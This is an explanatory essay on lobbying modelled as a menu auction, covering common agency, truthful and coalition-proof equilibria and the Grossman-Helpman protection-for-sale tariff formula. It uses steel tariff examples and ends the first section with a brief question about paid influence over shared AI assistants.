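# Lobbying as a menu auction and paid influence over shared AI assistants

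## Common agency: one decision-maker and several paying parties

In common agency, several parties try to influence one decision-maker. Lobbying over trade policy is a much-studied case. Suppose a government has to set the tariff on imported steel, a tax that importers pay at the border. Steelmakers want a high tariff because it lets them charge more at home. Carmakers buy a lot of steel, so they want a low tariff or none. Both industries offer money for the governing party's next campaign, and how much each gives depends on the tariff the government picks. The questions are which tariff the government will pick, how much each industry will pay, and what will happen to car buyers and workers in other trades that use steel, who have offered nothing.

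The campaign money in this story is an assumption, but the pressure is real. According to Expansión's *El freno al acero mexicano* (2026), five American steel associations wrote to President Trump in September 2026 to ask him to keep the 50 percent steel tariffs, while the Mexican government was negotiating to lower them. The associations cited jobs and national security.

### Who offers and who decides

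Economists use the word *principal* for a party that offers something to get the decision it wants, and *agent* for the party that makes the decision. (This use of "agent" is unrelated to "AI agents".) In the steel case, the two industries are the principals and the government is their agent. The government is called the agent, despite its authority over the industries, because the terms come from relationships in which one side pays and the other acts, such as the one between shareholders and the manager of their company.

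A *contribution schedule* lists what one principal will pay for each decision the agent might take. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, allow for illicit bribes but think implicit, and therefore legal, offers of campaign support are more typical. So a schedule need not be written down, and is best read as a shared understanding of who will give how much after which decision. The principals first choose their schedules simultaneously, with no binding deal among themselves. The agent then looks at all the schedules, makes a decision, and collects the payments promised for it. Martimort and Stole (2024), in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information*, describe these promises as enforceable, which is a strong assumption for campaign money because no court would make a donor pay.

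In an invented example, a government chooses between no tariff, a 10 percent tariff and a 25 percent tariff, and for now cares only about campaign money. All figures are in millions of dollars, and each industry's benefit is measured relative to the option it likes least.

| Tariff | Worth to steelmakers | Worth to carmakers | Steelmakers offer | Carmakers offer | Government would collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
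| None | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose the government chooses the 10 percent tariff. The steelmakers pay 3 for something worth 6 to them, so they come out 3 ahead, and no other schedule would leave them better off. To be sure of the 25 percent tariff, they would have to offer slightly more than 7, which would leave them with slightly less than 3. If they cut their offer for the 10 percent tariff from 3 to 2, the government would receive only 6 in all for choosing it and would switch, either to no tariff, which is worth nothing to the steelmakers, or to 25 percent, for which they would pay 7 and again keep 3. The carmakers are in the same position. They pay 4 for something worth 6 to them, so they come out 2 ahead. To be sure of no tariff, they would have to offer slightly more than 7, which would leave them with slightly less than 2.

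This is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The definition is weaker than it may sound. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in particular, and one game can have several of them, some of them plainly wasteful. (Which one to expect is the main problem of the theory, and the next section takes it up.)

Something close to the three-way tie in the last column has to happen, because if the government strictly preferred the 10 percent tariff, one of the industries could reduce its offer slightly and still get the same result. The bidders therefore reduce their offers until any further cut would make the government choose something else. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, treat the exact tie as a by-product of assuming that money is infinitely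 divisible.

The table also adds up dollars across parties as if a dollar meant the same to all of them. Economists speak of *transferable utility* when every payoff comes in money and a dollar that the payer gives up is worth exactly a dollar to the recipient. Bernheim and Whinston saw that this assumption might leave out what matters most in many real cases, because a party can sometimes do the decision-maker a large favour at little cost to itself. An industry job for a retiring regulator, which they mention as a subtle form of influence, might be such a favour. They dealt with the simplest version of this problem by multiplying each party's payments by a number that reflects how much a dollar of its spending benefits the decision-maker. Parties that can please the decision-maker at low cost then have more influence over the decision.

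Dixit and colleagues had a different complaint, about the assumption that everybody's payoff is a straight sum of money. Under that assumption, a policymaker who adds up the welfare of all citizens has no reason to care how income is spread among them. If the policymaker also has an efficient way to move money around, the model predicts that it will push the groups that make no offers down to bare subsistence. Dixit and colleagues thought this unrealistic and built a version without the assumption. The simpler version may do little harm in the study of a single tariff, but it is unsuitable for questions about who ends up rich or poor.

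### What changes when there are several principals

In the textbook problem with one principal, most of the difficulty comes from hidden information. Shareholders, for example, cannot watch everything their manager does, and the manager knows things about the business that they don't. If nothing were hidden, the principal could pay the agent just enough to do what the principal wanted.

With several principals, problems remain even when everyone has full information. Dixit and colleagues ask whether the principals and the agent can reach an outcome that is efficient for the whole group, and how they split the gains. An outcome is *efficient* for a group if no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. With transferable utility, the efficient outcome is the one with the largest total payoff. In the table, that is the 10 percent tariff, with a total of 12,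 compared with 9 for no tariff and 10 for the 25 percent tariff.

If the steelmakers were the only principal, they would get their 25 percent tariff for a token payment, because the government cares only about money, and they would keep nearly all of the 10 it is worth to them. With the carmakers also bidding, the steelmakers pay 3 for a 10 percent tariff, and the government's takings rise from almost nothing to 7. Dixit and colleagues find the same contrast in a more general setting. A single lobby that can make take-it-or-leave-it offers captures all the gains from dealing with the government. When there are two or more lobbies and the government can hand out cash directly, they bid against each other until the government captures all the gains. According to Bernheim and Whinston, the decision-maker does better the more the bidders disagree.

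None of this takes account of people who make no offers. The 10 percent tariff is the best outcome for the steelmakers, the carmakers and the government together, but it may still be bad for households that buy washing machines. Economists call a group that is able to make offers an *organised interest*. Everyone else the decision affects is unorganised, and their interests count only as far as the government cares about them. It may well care, and Dixit and colleagues suggest ethics, the wish to win the next election and the wish to prevent riots as possible reasons.

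Politics has many examples of common agency in this sense. Legislators answer to voters, contributors and party officials at once. Courts, the press and advocacy groups all influence regulators who formally answer to the legislature, and the member states of the European Union deal with common policymakers in Brussels. Bernheim and Whinston also gave more everyday examples, such as a secretary who works for several professors, each of whom wants their work done first.

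Bidding for a decision differs from bidding for a painting. At an ordinary auction of a single object, one bidder wins and pays, and the rest keep their money. If the bidders know one another's valuations, the painting goes in equilibrium to whoever values it most. If someone else won, they would pay no more than their own valuation, so the person who valued it most could have bid slightly above that price and still come out ahead.

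A tariff affects both industries, unlike an object that a single bidder wins at auction. Both industries may pay, and the government can settle on a compromise that is nobody's first choice, as it did in the table. Each bid therefore has to state how much the bidder would pay for each possible outcome, rather than give one price for one object. Bernheim and Whinston called this a *menu auction*. Their leading example was a public construction project made up of several contracts, where a builder might bid on one contract or on three together, and might quote a different price for each version of the specifications.

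### The vocabulary of trade protection

The best-known application of the model is to tariffs, and its tests use terms from trade economics.

A tariff raises the price of the imported good, which allows domestic producers to raise theirs. Buyers then pay more for every tonne, and the extra money goes to the treasury on foreign tonnes and to the mills on domestic ones. SMM's *Behind the USD 15 Billion Iowa Mill*, an analysis in the metals trade press, puts the American price of hot-rolled steel in mid-September 2026 at $1,285 a tonne and the world export price at $480, and attributes the $805 difference to the 50 percent tariff. That is too much to attribute to the tariff alone, since 50 percent of $480 is $240. Freight, scarce supply or other trade barriers presumably account for much of the rest. But even $240 a tonne gives the mills a reason to lobby. In CBS News' *Energy Secretary Chris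 Wright talks steel tariffs, the U.S. steel industry*, the chief executive of the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs tells his workers that the company would not be making money under any other president. When a reporter asks him how the government saved the plant they are standing in, he points to the tariffs.

A *non-tariff barrier* is any measure, other than a tariff, that keeps imports out or makes them more expensive, such as a quota (a cap on quantity), a licence, or a product standard that foreign firms find hard to meet. Some measures combine a tariff with a non-tariff barrier. Expansión describes one that Mexico may propose, under which a fixed volume of its steel would enter the United States at a low tariff or none, and anything above that would face the full rate. An early test of the theory used non-tariff barriers, not tariffs, to measure how protected American industries were.

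*Import penetration* measures how large imports are in a market. If domestic mills make 80 tonnes and importers bring in 20, with no exports, then imports are 20 percent of what buyers use, or 25 percent of what domestic mills make. Writers use both measures, so it helps to check which one a study uses. The tariff model uses the inverse of the second measure, domestic output divided by imports, which is 4 in this example.

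The *import-demand elasticity* is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by one percent. A 10 percent price rise cuts imports by about 20 percent if the elasticity is 2, and by about 5 percent if it is 0.5. Economists call the demand for imports inelastic in the second case.

The last term is *deadweight loss*, the part of the loss from a tariff that is nobody's gain. Suppose steel costs $100 a tonne on the world market and a $20 tariff raises the domestic price to $120. A builder who would have paid $110 for a tonne now goes without, so a benefit of $10 disappears. A domestic mill that spends $115 to make a tonne now makes it, although the country could have bought that tonne abroad for $100, so $15 of labour and materials is wasted. When a buyer pays the extra $20 to a mill that would have sold at $100 anyway, the $20 is a transfer from the buyer to the mill, which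 may be unfair but is not a deadweight loss.

The deadweight loss from a tariff rises with the elasticity of import demand. Suppose a country puts a 10 percent tariff on $1 billion of imports and the world price doesn't change. If the elasticity is 2, imports fall by about $200 million. The loss on each dollar of lost imports ranges from zero to 10 cents and averages about 5, so the deadweight loss is roughly $10 million. If the elasticity is 0.5, imports fall by only $50 million and the loss is about $2.5 million, a quarter as much. A government that gives some weight to the public's welfare therefore has less reason to avoid protecting an industry whose imports barely respond to price.

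### Where the idea came from

Bernheim and Whinston started from competitive bidding and treated political influence as one application among several. Their main result was that a menu auction always has equilibria in which the bids reflect the bidders' true preferences and the decision is efficient for the players. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) applied the model to trade policy, with industries buying protection from an incumbent government. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, Grossman and Helpman (2000) recalled that earlier approaches had been poorly suited to predicting why some industries get more protection than others, although most of the available evidence was about that question. The government in their model values both contributions and the general welfare, and the relative weight it gives each became the number that later researchers most wanted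 to measure. The journal version, *Protection for Sale* (1994), has 2,180 citations in the EconPapers index. In 1997, Grossman and Helpman worked with Avinash Dixit to remove the theory's assumption of transferable utility. Martimort and Stole have since extended the theory to an agent who knows something the principals don't, such as how much the government minds harming the public.

Bernheim and Whinston connected the idea to commerce from the beginning, pointing to brokers and sales agents who handle several manufacturers' goods at once. These intermediaries accounted for over $85 billion of the $695 billion of American wholesale trade in the 1972 census. An AI assistant, meaning a conversational system that many people use for answers, recommendations or purchases, can hold a similar position between sellers and buyers. A single assistant answers very many people, so even a small change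 in its answers may be worth paying for. Could advertisers, platforms, interest groups and governments bid over those answers as industries bid over tariffs, and if they did, whose interests would prevail?

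## The menu auction and its truthful equilibrium

A game like the one over the steel tariff can have many equilibria, which can lead to different decisions. Bernheim and Whinston therefore needed a reason to expect one kind over the others. They proposed the truthful equilibrium, which became what Martimort and Stole call a "workhorse" of applied work on trade, public finance and political economy.

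### The game

An agent has to choose one action, s, from a list. Several bidders (the principals) care about the choice, and g_i(s) is what action s is worth to bidder i in dollars, before any payment. Each bidder names an offer, f_i(s), for every action on the list, and no offer may be below zero. The agent may have preferences of its own, so d(s) stands for what the action costs the agent, again in dollars. The bidders make their offers simultaneously, and the agent then picks the action that maximises

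f_1(s) + f_2(s) + … + f_M(s) − d(s),

where M is the number of bidders. Bidder i's net payoff from the chosen action is n_i = g_i(s) − f_i(s).

A model with a floor of zero on offers can also represent negative ones. Builders who bid for a public contract, for example, ask for money instead of offering it, so their offers are negative, down to some limit. Bernheim and Whinston prove that any game with such limits is equivalent to one with a floor of zero, once the payoffs are shifted to match.

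They also work out which sets of offers are Nash equilibria. In an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by paying the agent just enough to switch to another action. In addition, for every bidder, the actions the agent likes best include one for which that bidder offers nothing, which is why the tariff table has a tie. The agent therefore ends up with exactly what it could have had if any one bidder had offered nothing and the rest had kept their offers.

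### An object in two pieces

In Bernheim and Whinston's first example, an agent sells an object that comes in two pieces, X1 and X2. There are two bidders, A and B, and the agent doesn't care who gets what. The table gives the bidders' valuations and their offers in two of the game's equilibria.

| What the bidder gets | Worth to A | Worth to B | Wasteful: A offers | Wasteful: B offers | Truthful: A offers | Truthful: B offers |
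|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both pieces | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The best division gives X1 to A and X2 to B, which is worth 12 in total. In the wasteful equilibrium, each bidder offers 7 for the whole object and nothing for a single piece. The agent sells the whole object to A, who gains 1 after paying. B gets nothing, and the total value is only 8.

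Neither bidder can fix this alone. To win only X1, A would have to pay 7, because B offers nothing for X2 and the agent can get 7 by selling B the whole object. But X1 is worth only 6 to A. B has the same problem with X2, so each bids only for the whole object because the other does. Bernheim and Whinston list five more equilibria of this game, and in three of them A and B each win the piece that the other values more.

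A *truthful* schedule is one in which the differences between a bidder's offers equal the differences in what the actions are worth to it, except that offers stop at zero. The bidder in effect chooses one number, the amount n_i that it means to keep, and offers

f_i(s) = max{g_i(s) − n_i, 0}.

In the truthful equilibrium, A means to keep 5 and B means to keep 4, which gives the offers in the last two columns. The agent can collect 3 by selling X1 to A and X2 to B, or 3 by selling everything to either of them. It chooses the efficient division. A pays 1 and B pays 2, so the net payoffs are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for the agent. (The word "truthful" applies only to the differences. A offers 1 for something worth 6 to it, which is hardly candid, but it accurately reveals that both pieces together are worth 2 more to it than X1 alone.)

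Each bidder pays the value that the other loses because of its presence. Without A, B would get both pieces, worth 7 to it. With A there, B gets only X2, worth 6, so A pays the difference of 1. Without B, A would get both pieces, worth 8 to it. With B there, A gets only X1, worth 6, so B pays 2. The Groves-Clarke mechanism, designed to give people no reason to misstate their valuations, uses the same payment rule. Bernheim and Whinston prove that net payoffs in a truthful equilibrium always match those under the mechanism when there are two bidders and the agent has no preferences of its own. In that case there is also only one truthful equilibrium.

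The truthful equilibrium is the worst of the six listed for the agent, who collects between 5 and 7 in the others. Neither bidder gets more in any of the others than in the truthful one.

### Why truthful offers lead to the efficient action

Bernheim and Whinston prove in Theorem 1 that a bidder always has a truthful schedule among its best replies, whatever the others offer. Any best reply can be replaced with a truthful schedule that offers the same amount for the action the agent was going to pick. If the agent still picks that action, the bidder's payoff is unchanged. If the agent switches, the bidder's offer for the new action must have gone up, so it is above zero. A truthful bidder gets the same net payoff from every action for which it offers something, so its payoff is again unchanged.

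By Theorem 2, every truthful equilibrium leads to an action with the largest possible *joint surplus*, meaning the action's total value to the bidders minus its cost to the agent. Suppose the agent picked some action when another had a joint surplus 5 higher. Truthful offers rise at least one for one with an action's value to the bidder, so the total offered for the other action, minus the agent's cost, would also be at least 5 higher, and the agent would have picked that action instead.

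The same theorem determines how much the bidders can keep. Any group of bidders can keep at most what its presence adds, which is the largest joint surplus that the agent and all the bidders can reach minus the largest that the agent and the remaining bidders could reach without the group. In a truthful equilibrium, no bidder could keep more without exceeding one of these limits.

An example with three bidders and three actions has a surprising result. The agent again has no preferences of its own.

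| Action | Worth to bidder 1 | Worth to bidder 2 | Worth to bidder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 16 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The first action wins, and each of the three bidders values it at 10. Bidder 3 keeps only 1 of its 10, while bidders 1 and 2 together keep 17 of their 20.

Each side's payment depends on what the agent would do without it. Without bidder 3's money, the agent would choose the second action, which bidders 1 and 2 together value 9 more than the first (29 against 20), so bidder 3 has to pay 9 to keep the agent on the first action. Without money from bidders 1 and 2, the agent would choose the third action, which bidder 3 values only 3 more than the first (13 against 10), so bidders 1 and 2 together pay 3. The theory doesn't determine how they split it, so each may keep anything from 7 to 10. The agent collects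 12, three quarters of it from bidder 3.

### Bidders who can talk to each other

Even in a Nash equilibrium, two bidders might gain by changing their offers together. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group of bidders can reach an agreement that would benefit its members and that none of them would want to break, even without a contract.

The three-bidder game has an equilibrium that fails this test. Bernheim and Whinston mention one with payoffs of 16, 0 and 0, which these offers would produce. Bidder 1 offers nothing, bidder 2 offers 13 for the second action and bidder 3 offers 13 for the third. The agent picks the second action, so bidder 1 gets 16 without paying and the other two gain nothing. Neither of them can do better alone, because moving the agent to the first action would cost 13 and is worth only 10 to each. Together they can do better if each cuts its offer for its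 favourite action from 13 to 6 and offers 3 for the first action. The agent can then collect no more than 6 from any action. If it picks the first, bidders 2 and 3 each keep 7, and neither can gain by breaking the agreement.

By Theorem 3, all truthful equilibria are coalition-proof, and coalition-proof equilibria give the bidders the same set of possible payoffs as truthful ones. The offers may differ without affecting the result. In the two-piece example, A could offer 1 instead of 0 for X2. So if bidders can talk to each other, the theory predicts the truthful outcome even when their schedules are not truthful.

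### Who has influence

When the agent values everybody's dollars equally, it picks the action with the largest joint surplus, whoever the bidders are. That changes when some parties can please the agent more cheaply than others. If the agent values a dollar of party i's spending at λ_i dollars and has no other preferences, it picks the action that maximises

λ_1 g_1(s) + λ_2 g_2(s) + … + λ_M g_M(s).

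In the tariff example, the carmakers would gain 3 and the steelmakers would lose 6 if the tariff went from 10 percent to zero. The government would therefore choose no tariff if it valued each dollar the carmakers spent more than twice as much as each dollar the steelmakers spent.

A party doesn't gain influence by caring more about an outcome it won't get. Suppose the whole object in the two-piece example were worth 9 to A instead of 8. The agent would still split it, and A would still keep 5, but B would have to pay 3 instead of 2 to stop the agent from selling everything to A. The agent's income would rise from 3 to 4 because the bidders disagree more. At the extreme, when two bidders compete for shares of a fixed sum and the agent doesn't mind who gets it, the agent ends up with the whole sum.

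### Efficient for whom

In all three theorems, "efficient" means efficient for the bidders and the agent only. Bernheim and Whinston's discussion of sales agents shows how little that may mean for anyone else. Suppose several competing manufacturers hire the same firm to market their products. Each sets its own price and, if it makes truthful offers, pays the firm a commission equal to the price minus the cost of making one more unit. The firm then chooses the marketing that maximises the manufacturers' combined profit at those prices, much as a cartel would, even though they have made no agreement and appear to be competing. (Bernheim and Whinston presume that competition between marketing firms returns the money to the manufacturers through fees or extra services.) The outcome is efficient for the manufacturers and the firm, but this doesn't take account of their customers, who are not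 players in the game.

Any concern the agent has for people who make no offers is part of its own cost, d(s), and works like another offer on their behalf. Dixit and colleagues prove that if a government's objective rises with the welfare of every citizen, the truthful equilibrium is efficient for the whole society, given the contributions and policies available. This guarantee is modest, because an efficient policy can still take a great deal from the unorganised to give to the organised.

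### Would real bidders make truthful offers?

By Theorem 1, a bidder loses nothing by replying truthfully, but it may gain nothing either. In the wasteful equilibrium of the two-piece example, suppose A switches to a truthful schedule that keeps its net payoff at 1, offering 5 for X1, 4 for X2 and 7 for both. B can then win X2 for 2, for a net payoff of 4. The switch removes the waste, but B gets the whole gain, so it is hard to see why A would make it if the game is played only once.

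There is also experimental evidence against the truthful equilibrium. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, proposed a rival, the natural equilibrium, in which each bidder offers money for at most one action. The wasteful equilibrium above is an example. They then tested a game in the laboratory where the two kinds of equilibrium lead to different decisions. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's decision in 65 percent of matches and the truthful equilibrium's in less than 5 percent.

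Kirchsteiger and Prat also showed that a natural equilibrium always exists and takes much less computation to find than a truthful one. Bernheim and Whinston had described truthful strategies as "extremely simple", which is a fair description of the schedule, since a bidder who knows how much to keep only has to subtract. Working out how much to keep is harder because the limits in Theorem 2 apply to every possible group of bidders, and the number of groups rises from 7 with three bidders to 1,023 with ten.

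This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model to predict particular decisions, although one laboratory game can't settle what experienced lobbyists do. Lobbies that deal with the same ministry for years have time to talk to each other, and the coalition-proofness argument is about bidders who talk. Dixit and colleagues also argue that bidders may all come to expect truthful offers, because a bidder loses nothing by making them and they lead to an efficient result. Bidders already know each other's payoffs, so they have nothing to hide, and each can still try to get as much as it can. This defence explains why bidders might settle on the truthful equilibrium, but not how they would leave an inefficient one without talking.

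Uncertainty might give bidders a reason to bid seriously on every option, though Bernheim and Whinston were doubtful. Bidders who were unsure of each other's valuations would still have no reason to make a serious offer for a single piece if nobody with any plausible valuation ever made one. Krishna and Tranæs (2003), in *Menu Auctions with Demand Uncertainty*, found that a different kind of uncertainty does give them a reason. In their model, one buyer purchases a good from several suppliers, who submit their bids before anyone knows how much the buyer will need. Each supplier asks for one payment that depends on how much it supplies and another that depends on the total the buyer needs.

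Their model has only one equilibrium, and for every level of demand it matches the truthful one. Each supplier receives a variable payment equal to its true production cost and a fixed payment equal to the amount total costs would rise without it. The equilibrium is unique, roughly, because suppliers can't coordinate on a few serious offers when they don't know which quantities will matter. This answers the objection that there are too many equilibria, at least for services Krishna and Tranæs have in mind, such as electricity and snow removal. But the proof relies on a divisible good and smoothly rising costs, and many political decisions involve neither.

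The original model also assumes that bidders know each other's payoffs. Bernheim and Whinston admit that this is restrictive but point out that builders usually have a good idea of each other's costs. The agent needs to know only the offers and its own preferences. It seems reasonable to assume that two industries that have fought over the same tariff for decades know each other's payoffs, but it is less reasonable to assume that they know exactly how much the government minds a given tariff.

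### When payoffs are not sums of money

Dixit and colleagues dropped the assumption of transferable utility and redefined a truthful offer as the payment that would leave the principal exactly as well off as in equilibrium. A principal still has a truthful best reply, and the equilibrium is still efficient for the players.

Their argument for efficiency is by contradiction. Suppose another decision, with different payments, would make one player better off and none worse off. The principals' truthful schedules already offer the agent at least those payments for that decision, and the agent did not prefer it, so the player who would gain must be a principal. But that principal could have got the better decision by offering the payment in question, so its equilibrium schedule was not a best reply.

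With money payoffs, one can first find the action with the largest joint surplus and then work out who pays what. Without them, the choice of action depends on how well off each party ends up, so the action and the division of the gains have to be solved for together.

Dixit and colleagues applied this version to a government that can hand out cash grants as well as tax or subsidise goods. In equilibrium it uses only the grants, because taxes and subsidies on goods waste resources. The grants also let the government capture all the gains from two or more lobbies. If one stops paying, the government can redirect its grant to the others, which return the money in full under their truthful offers. Each lobby ends up worse off than if nobody had lobbied, but each would want to start if nobody else were lobbying, so they face a prisoners' dilemma. The lobbies might therefore all support a constitutional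 ban on cash grants, even though it would leave the government with wasteful tools such as production subsidies.

Later work has corrected and extended this version. Ko, in *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints*, notes that an equilibrium may not exist under Dixit and colleagues' definition. Ko changes the definitions and shows that a coalition-proof equilibrium then exists and that truthful and coalition-proof equilibria still give the same payoffs, even when bidders have limited budgets. Boultzis (2019), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, gives more general conditions under which truthful equilibria are plausible and efficient, and applies them to lobbies whose contributions affect one another.

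### When only the agent knows its own preferences

Private information on the agent's side is more harmful, because the outcome may no longer be efficient even for the players. In Martimort and Stole's model, the agent chooses a quantity, such as the size of a budget or the strictness of a rule, and only the agent knows how much it dislikes a larger one. A lobby that offers enough to move a reluctant agent overpays a more willing one. To limit this overpayment, each lobby offers less than the decision is worth to it, and offers nothing to sway agents who are too reluctant.

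A lobby that gains v from each extra unit effectively pushes the official with a force of v − F(θ)/f(θ), or zero if that is negative. Here θ is the official's reluctance, F(θ) is the probability that an official is no more reluctant than that, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. If reluctance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the formula becomes v − θ. A single lobby with a stake of 2 would then push an official whose reluctance is 0.6 with a force of 1.4, while four lobbies with a stake of 0.5 each would not push this official at all. Dividing the same total stake among more lobbies makes no difference to the decision when the official's preferences are public. Martimort and Stole find that when those preferences are private, the lobbies' influence disappears as the number of equal lobbies grows. They compare this to a tragedy of the commons, since each lobby tries to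 reduce its own payments and ignores the effect on the others.

This game also has many equilibria, and Martimort and Stole concentrate on one they call the *maximal allocation*. In some other equilibria, the range of quantities the agent might choose has gaps, because the lobbies stop paying for anything inside them. The maximal allocation has no such artificial gaps, and the agent is better off with it than in the equilibria with gaps that they construct. Wherever agents with different preferences choose different quantities in an equilibrium, those quantities are the same as in the maximal allocation. Martimort and Stole know of no version of coalition-proofness for this setting, so Bernheim and Whinston's best argument for the truthful equilibrium has no counterpart here yet.

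In one of Martimort and Stole's examples, a legislator divides a budget between two groups that value money equally. If the groups knew the legislator's preferences, their efforts would cancel out, and a legislator who leaned slightly towards the second group might give the first group 40 percent. When the groups don't know, each concentrates its offers on legislators who already lean its way, and the same legislator gives the first group only 20 percent. With the example's numbers, two thirds of possible legislators would give the whole budget to one group.

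## The protection-for-sale formula and why being organised matters

Grossman and Helpman applied the simpler version of the menu auction, with money payoffs and no hidden information, to a textbook model of a small trading economy and derived a formula for the tariff on each industry's product. Under this formula, two economically identical industries can have very different tariffs if only one has a lobby.

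### The economy and the government

Everyone in the model can work, and workers can move freely between industries. Some people also own a *specific factor*, an input that is useful in only one industry, such as a blast furnace or a steelworker's training. One good takes only labour to make, and its price fixes the wage. A higher steel price therefore doesn't raise wages, so the whole gain goes to the owners of steel's specific factor. When the price rises by $1 a tonne, their income rises by $1 for every tonne the industry makes.

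The country in the model is too small to affect world prices. A large country can use a tariff to push down what foreigners charge, so its government has a reason to impose one even without lobbies. In a small country, a tariff always makes the citizens as a whole worse off, so every tariff in the model comes from lobbying. The government shares the revenue equally among all citizens, and taxes them equally if it has to pay for subsidies. Demand for each good depends only on its own price, so we can work out each tariff separately.

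Grossman and Helpman take as given that the owners of the specific factor have a lobby in only some industries. The organised share, α_L, is the share of the population that belongs to a lobby. Lobby members are also consumers and taxpayers, so the steel lobby wants steel to be expensive and everything else to be cheap.

The government chooses tariffs and subsidies to maximise

C + aW,

where C is total contributions, W is the total welfare of all citizens, lobby members included, and a is the welfare weight. If a is 5, the government will accept a policy that costs the public $1 only if it brings in at least $5 in contributions.

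Politicians may give welfare the weight a because it helps them win votes, rather than because they are public-spirited. In later work, Grossman and Helpman modelled an election between two parties that want as many votes as possible and can spend contributions on advertising. Each party again maximises a weighted average of contributions and welfare, although only the welfare of well-informed voters counts. The weight on welfare is higher when more voters are well informed and when advertising sways the rest less.

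### From truthful offers to a tariff

Since a truthful offer is a lobby's welfare minus a constant, the government adds up the lobbies' welfare when it adds up their offers, and the constants don't affect its choice. It picks the policy that maximises

aW + (the combined welfare of the organised groups).

The government values a dollar that goes to an unorganised citizen at *a*, and a dollar that goes to a lobby member at *a* + 1. The ratio is 6 to 5 if *a* is 5, but only 51 to 50 if *a* is 50.

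The offers have to be truthful only for policies close to the one the government chooses. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, see no clear reason for lobbies in a one-off game to be truthful even there. But Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, reached the same tariffs by replacing the auction with a bargain between the government and the lobbies. The payments depend more than the tariffs do on how the parties deal with each other.

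To find the tariff on steel, suppose the government raises the domestic price by a small amount, say $1. Let p be the domestic price, p* the world price, x domestic output and m imports. Let m′, which is negative, be the change in imports when the domestic price rises by $1.

The mills' owners gain x. Buyers lose x + m, because they pay $1 more for every tonne. The treasury collects $1 more on each tonne still imported but loses the tariff, p − p*, on each tonne no longer imported, so its revenue changes by m + (p − p*)m′. When these changes are added up, the transfers cancel, leaving the country with (p − p*)m′, the extra deadweight loss.

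The government gives that loss a weight of a. It also counts what happens to lobby members. If steel is organised, they include the mills' owners, who gain x. As a share α_L of the population, they also bear that share of the buyers' loss and receive that share of the revenue. At the tariff the government likes best, a small further rise makes no difference to the total, so

(I − α_L)x + (a + α_L)(p − p*)m′ = 0,

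where I is 1 if the industry is organised and 0 if it is not. The first term is what lobby members as a group gain at everyone else's expense when steel becomes dearer. The second is the deadweight loss, with the weight the government gives it.

Now write z for domestic output divided by imports (x/m), e for the import-demand elasticity (−m′p/m) and t for the tariff rate, so that p = (1 + t)p*. Rearranging gives the protection-for-sale formula:

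t/(1 + t) = [(I − α_L)/(a + α_L)] × (z/e).

The left-hand side is the tariff as a share of the domestic price, not the world price. For instance, a tariff of 25 percent of the world price is 20 percent of the domestic price.

### What the formula implies

Suppose a fifth of the population belongs to some lobby, so α_L is 0.2. The country makes 80 tonnes of steel for every 20 it imports, and the import-demand elasticity e is 2, so z is 4 and z/e is 2. The table gives the tariff for two values of a. A negative tariff is an import subsidy.

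| | a = 5 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel is organised | 44% | 3.3% |
| Steel is not organised | −7% | −0.8% |

When a = 5 and the industry is organised, the right-hand side of the formula is (0.8/5.2) × 2, or about 0.31, which gives a tariff of about 44 percent. Without a lobby, it is (−0.2/5.2) × 2, or about −0.08, which gives an import subsidy of about 7 percent.

The 44 percent figure is easy to check. If the world price is $100 a tonne, the domestic price is about $144. Raising the domestic price by another $1 would bring the mills $80 more. Lobby members would pay a fifth of that as buyers, so as a group they would gain $64 from everyone else. The higher price would also cut imports by about 0.28 tonnes, and the country loses $44 on each tonne it stops importing, so the deadweight loss would grow by about $12.30. Multiplied by 5.2, this is also about $64, so the government has no reason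 to raise or lower the price.

The model predicts an import subsidy for steel when the steelmakers have no lobby. Nobody then offers money to make steel expensive, but the members of other lobbies buy steel and will pay a little to have it cheaper. Governments rarely subsidise imports, so this prediction is a weak point of the model. The trade economist Wilfred Ethier complained that the early tests, which supported the theory, had not looked at this prediction. The subsidy disappears if lobby members are a negligible share of the population, because they then save too little as consumers to make the subsidy worth bidding for.

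For an organised industry, the tariff rises with z. Goldberg and Maggi explain that an industry with large output has more to gain from a higher price, while a country with few imports has less to lose from taxing them. A high elasticity lowers the tariff because it raises the deadweight loss. For an unorganised industry, a higher z means a larger subsidy instead. Imai and colleagues note that critics find the prediction for organised industries counter-intuitive, since one might expect industries that are losing their home market to imports to get the most protection.

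The tariff can't be read directly off the formula, because output, imports and the elasticity also depend on the price. If a were 1 in the example and z/e stayed at 2, the right-hand side would be about 1.33. That would make the tariff larger than the domestic price that includes it, which is impossible, so z/e would have to change.

As a rises, the tariff shrinks towards zero. The formula also gives free trade, whatever the value of a, when every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, because I and α_L are then both 1. Other lobby members lose whatever the steelmakers gain from their customers, so only the deadweight loss affects the government's choice. A country with low tariffs may therefore have a government that cares a great deal about the public, or one that would sell almost any policy but faces lobbies whose demands cancel out.

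### What the lobbies pay

As with the two-piece object, each lobby pays for the harm its presence does to the other lobbies. It also pays for the harm to the public, as weighted by the government. Imai and colleagues show that with truthful offers, lobby i's payment equals

(aW + the other lobbies' welfare, if lobby i offers nothing) − (aW + the other lobbies' welfare, if it takes part).

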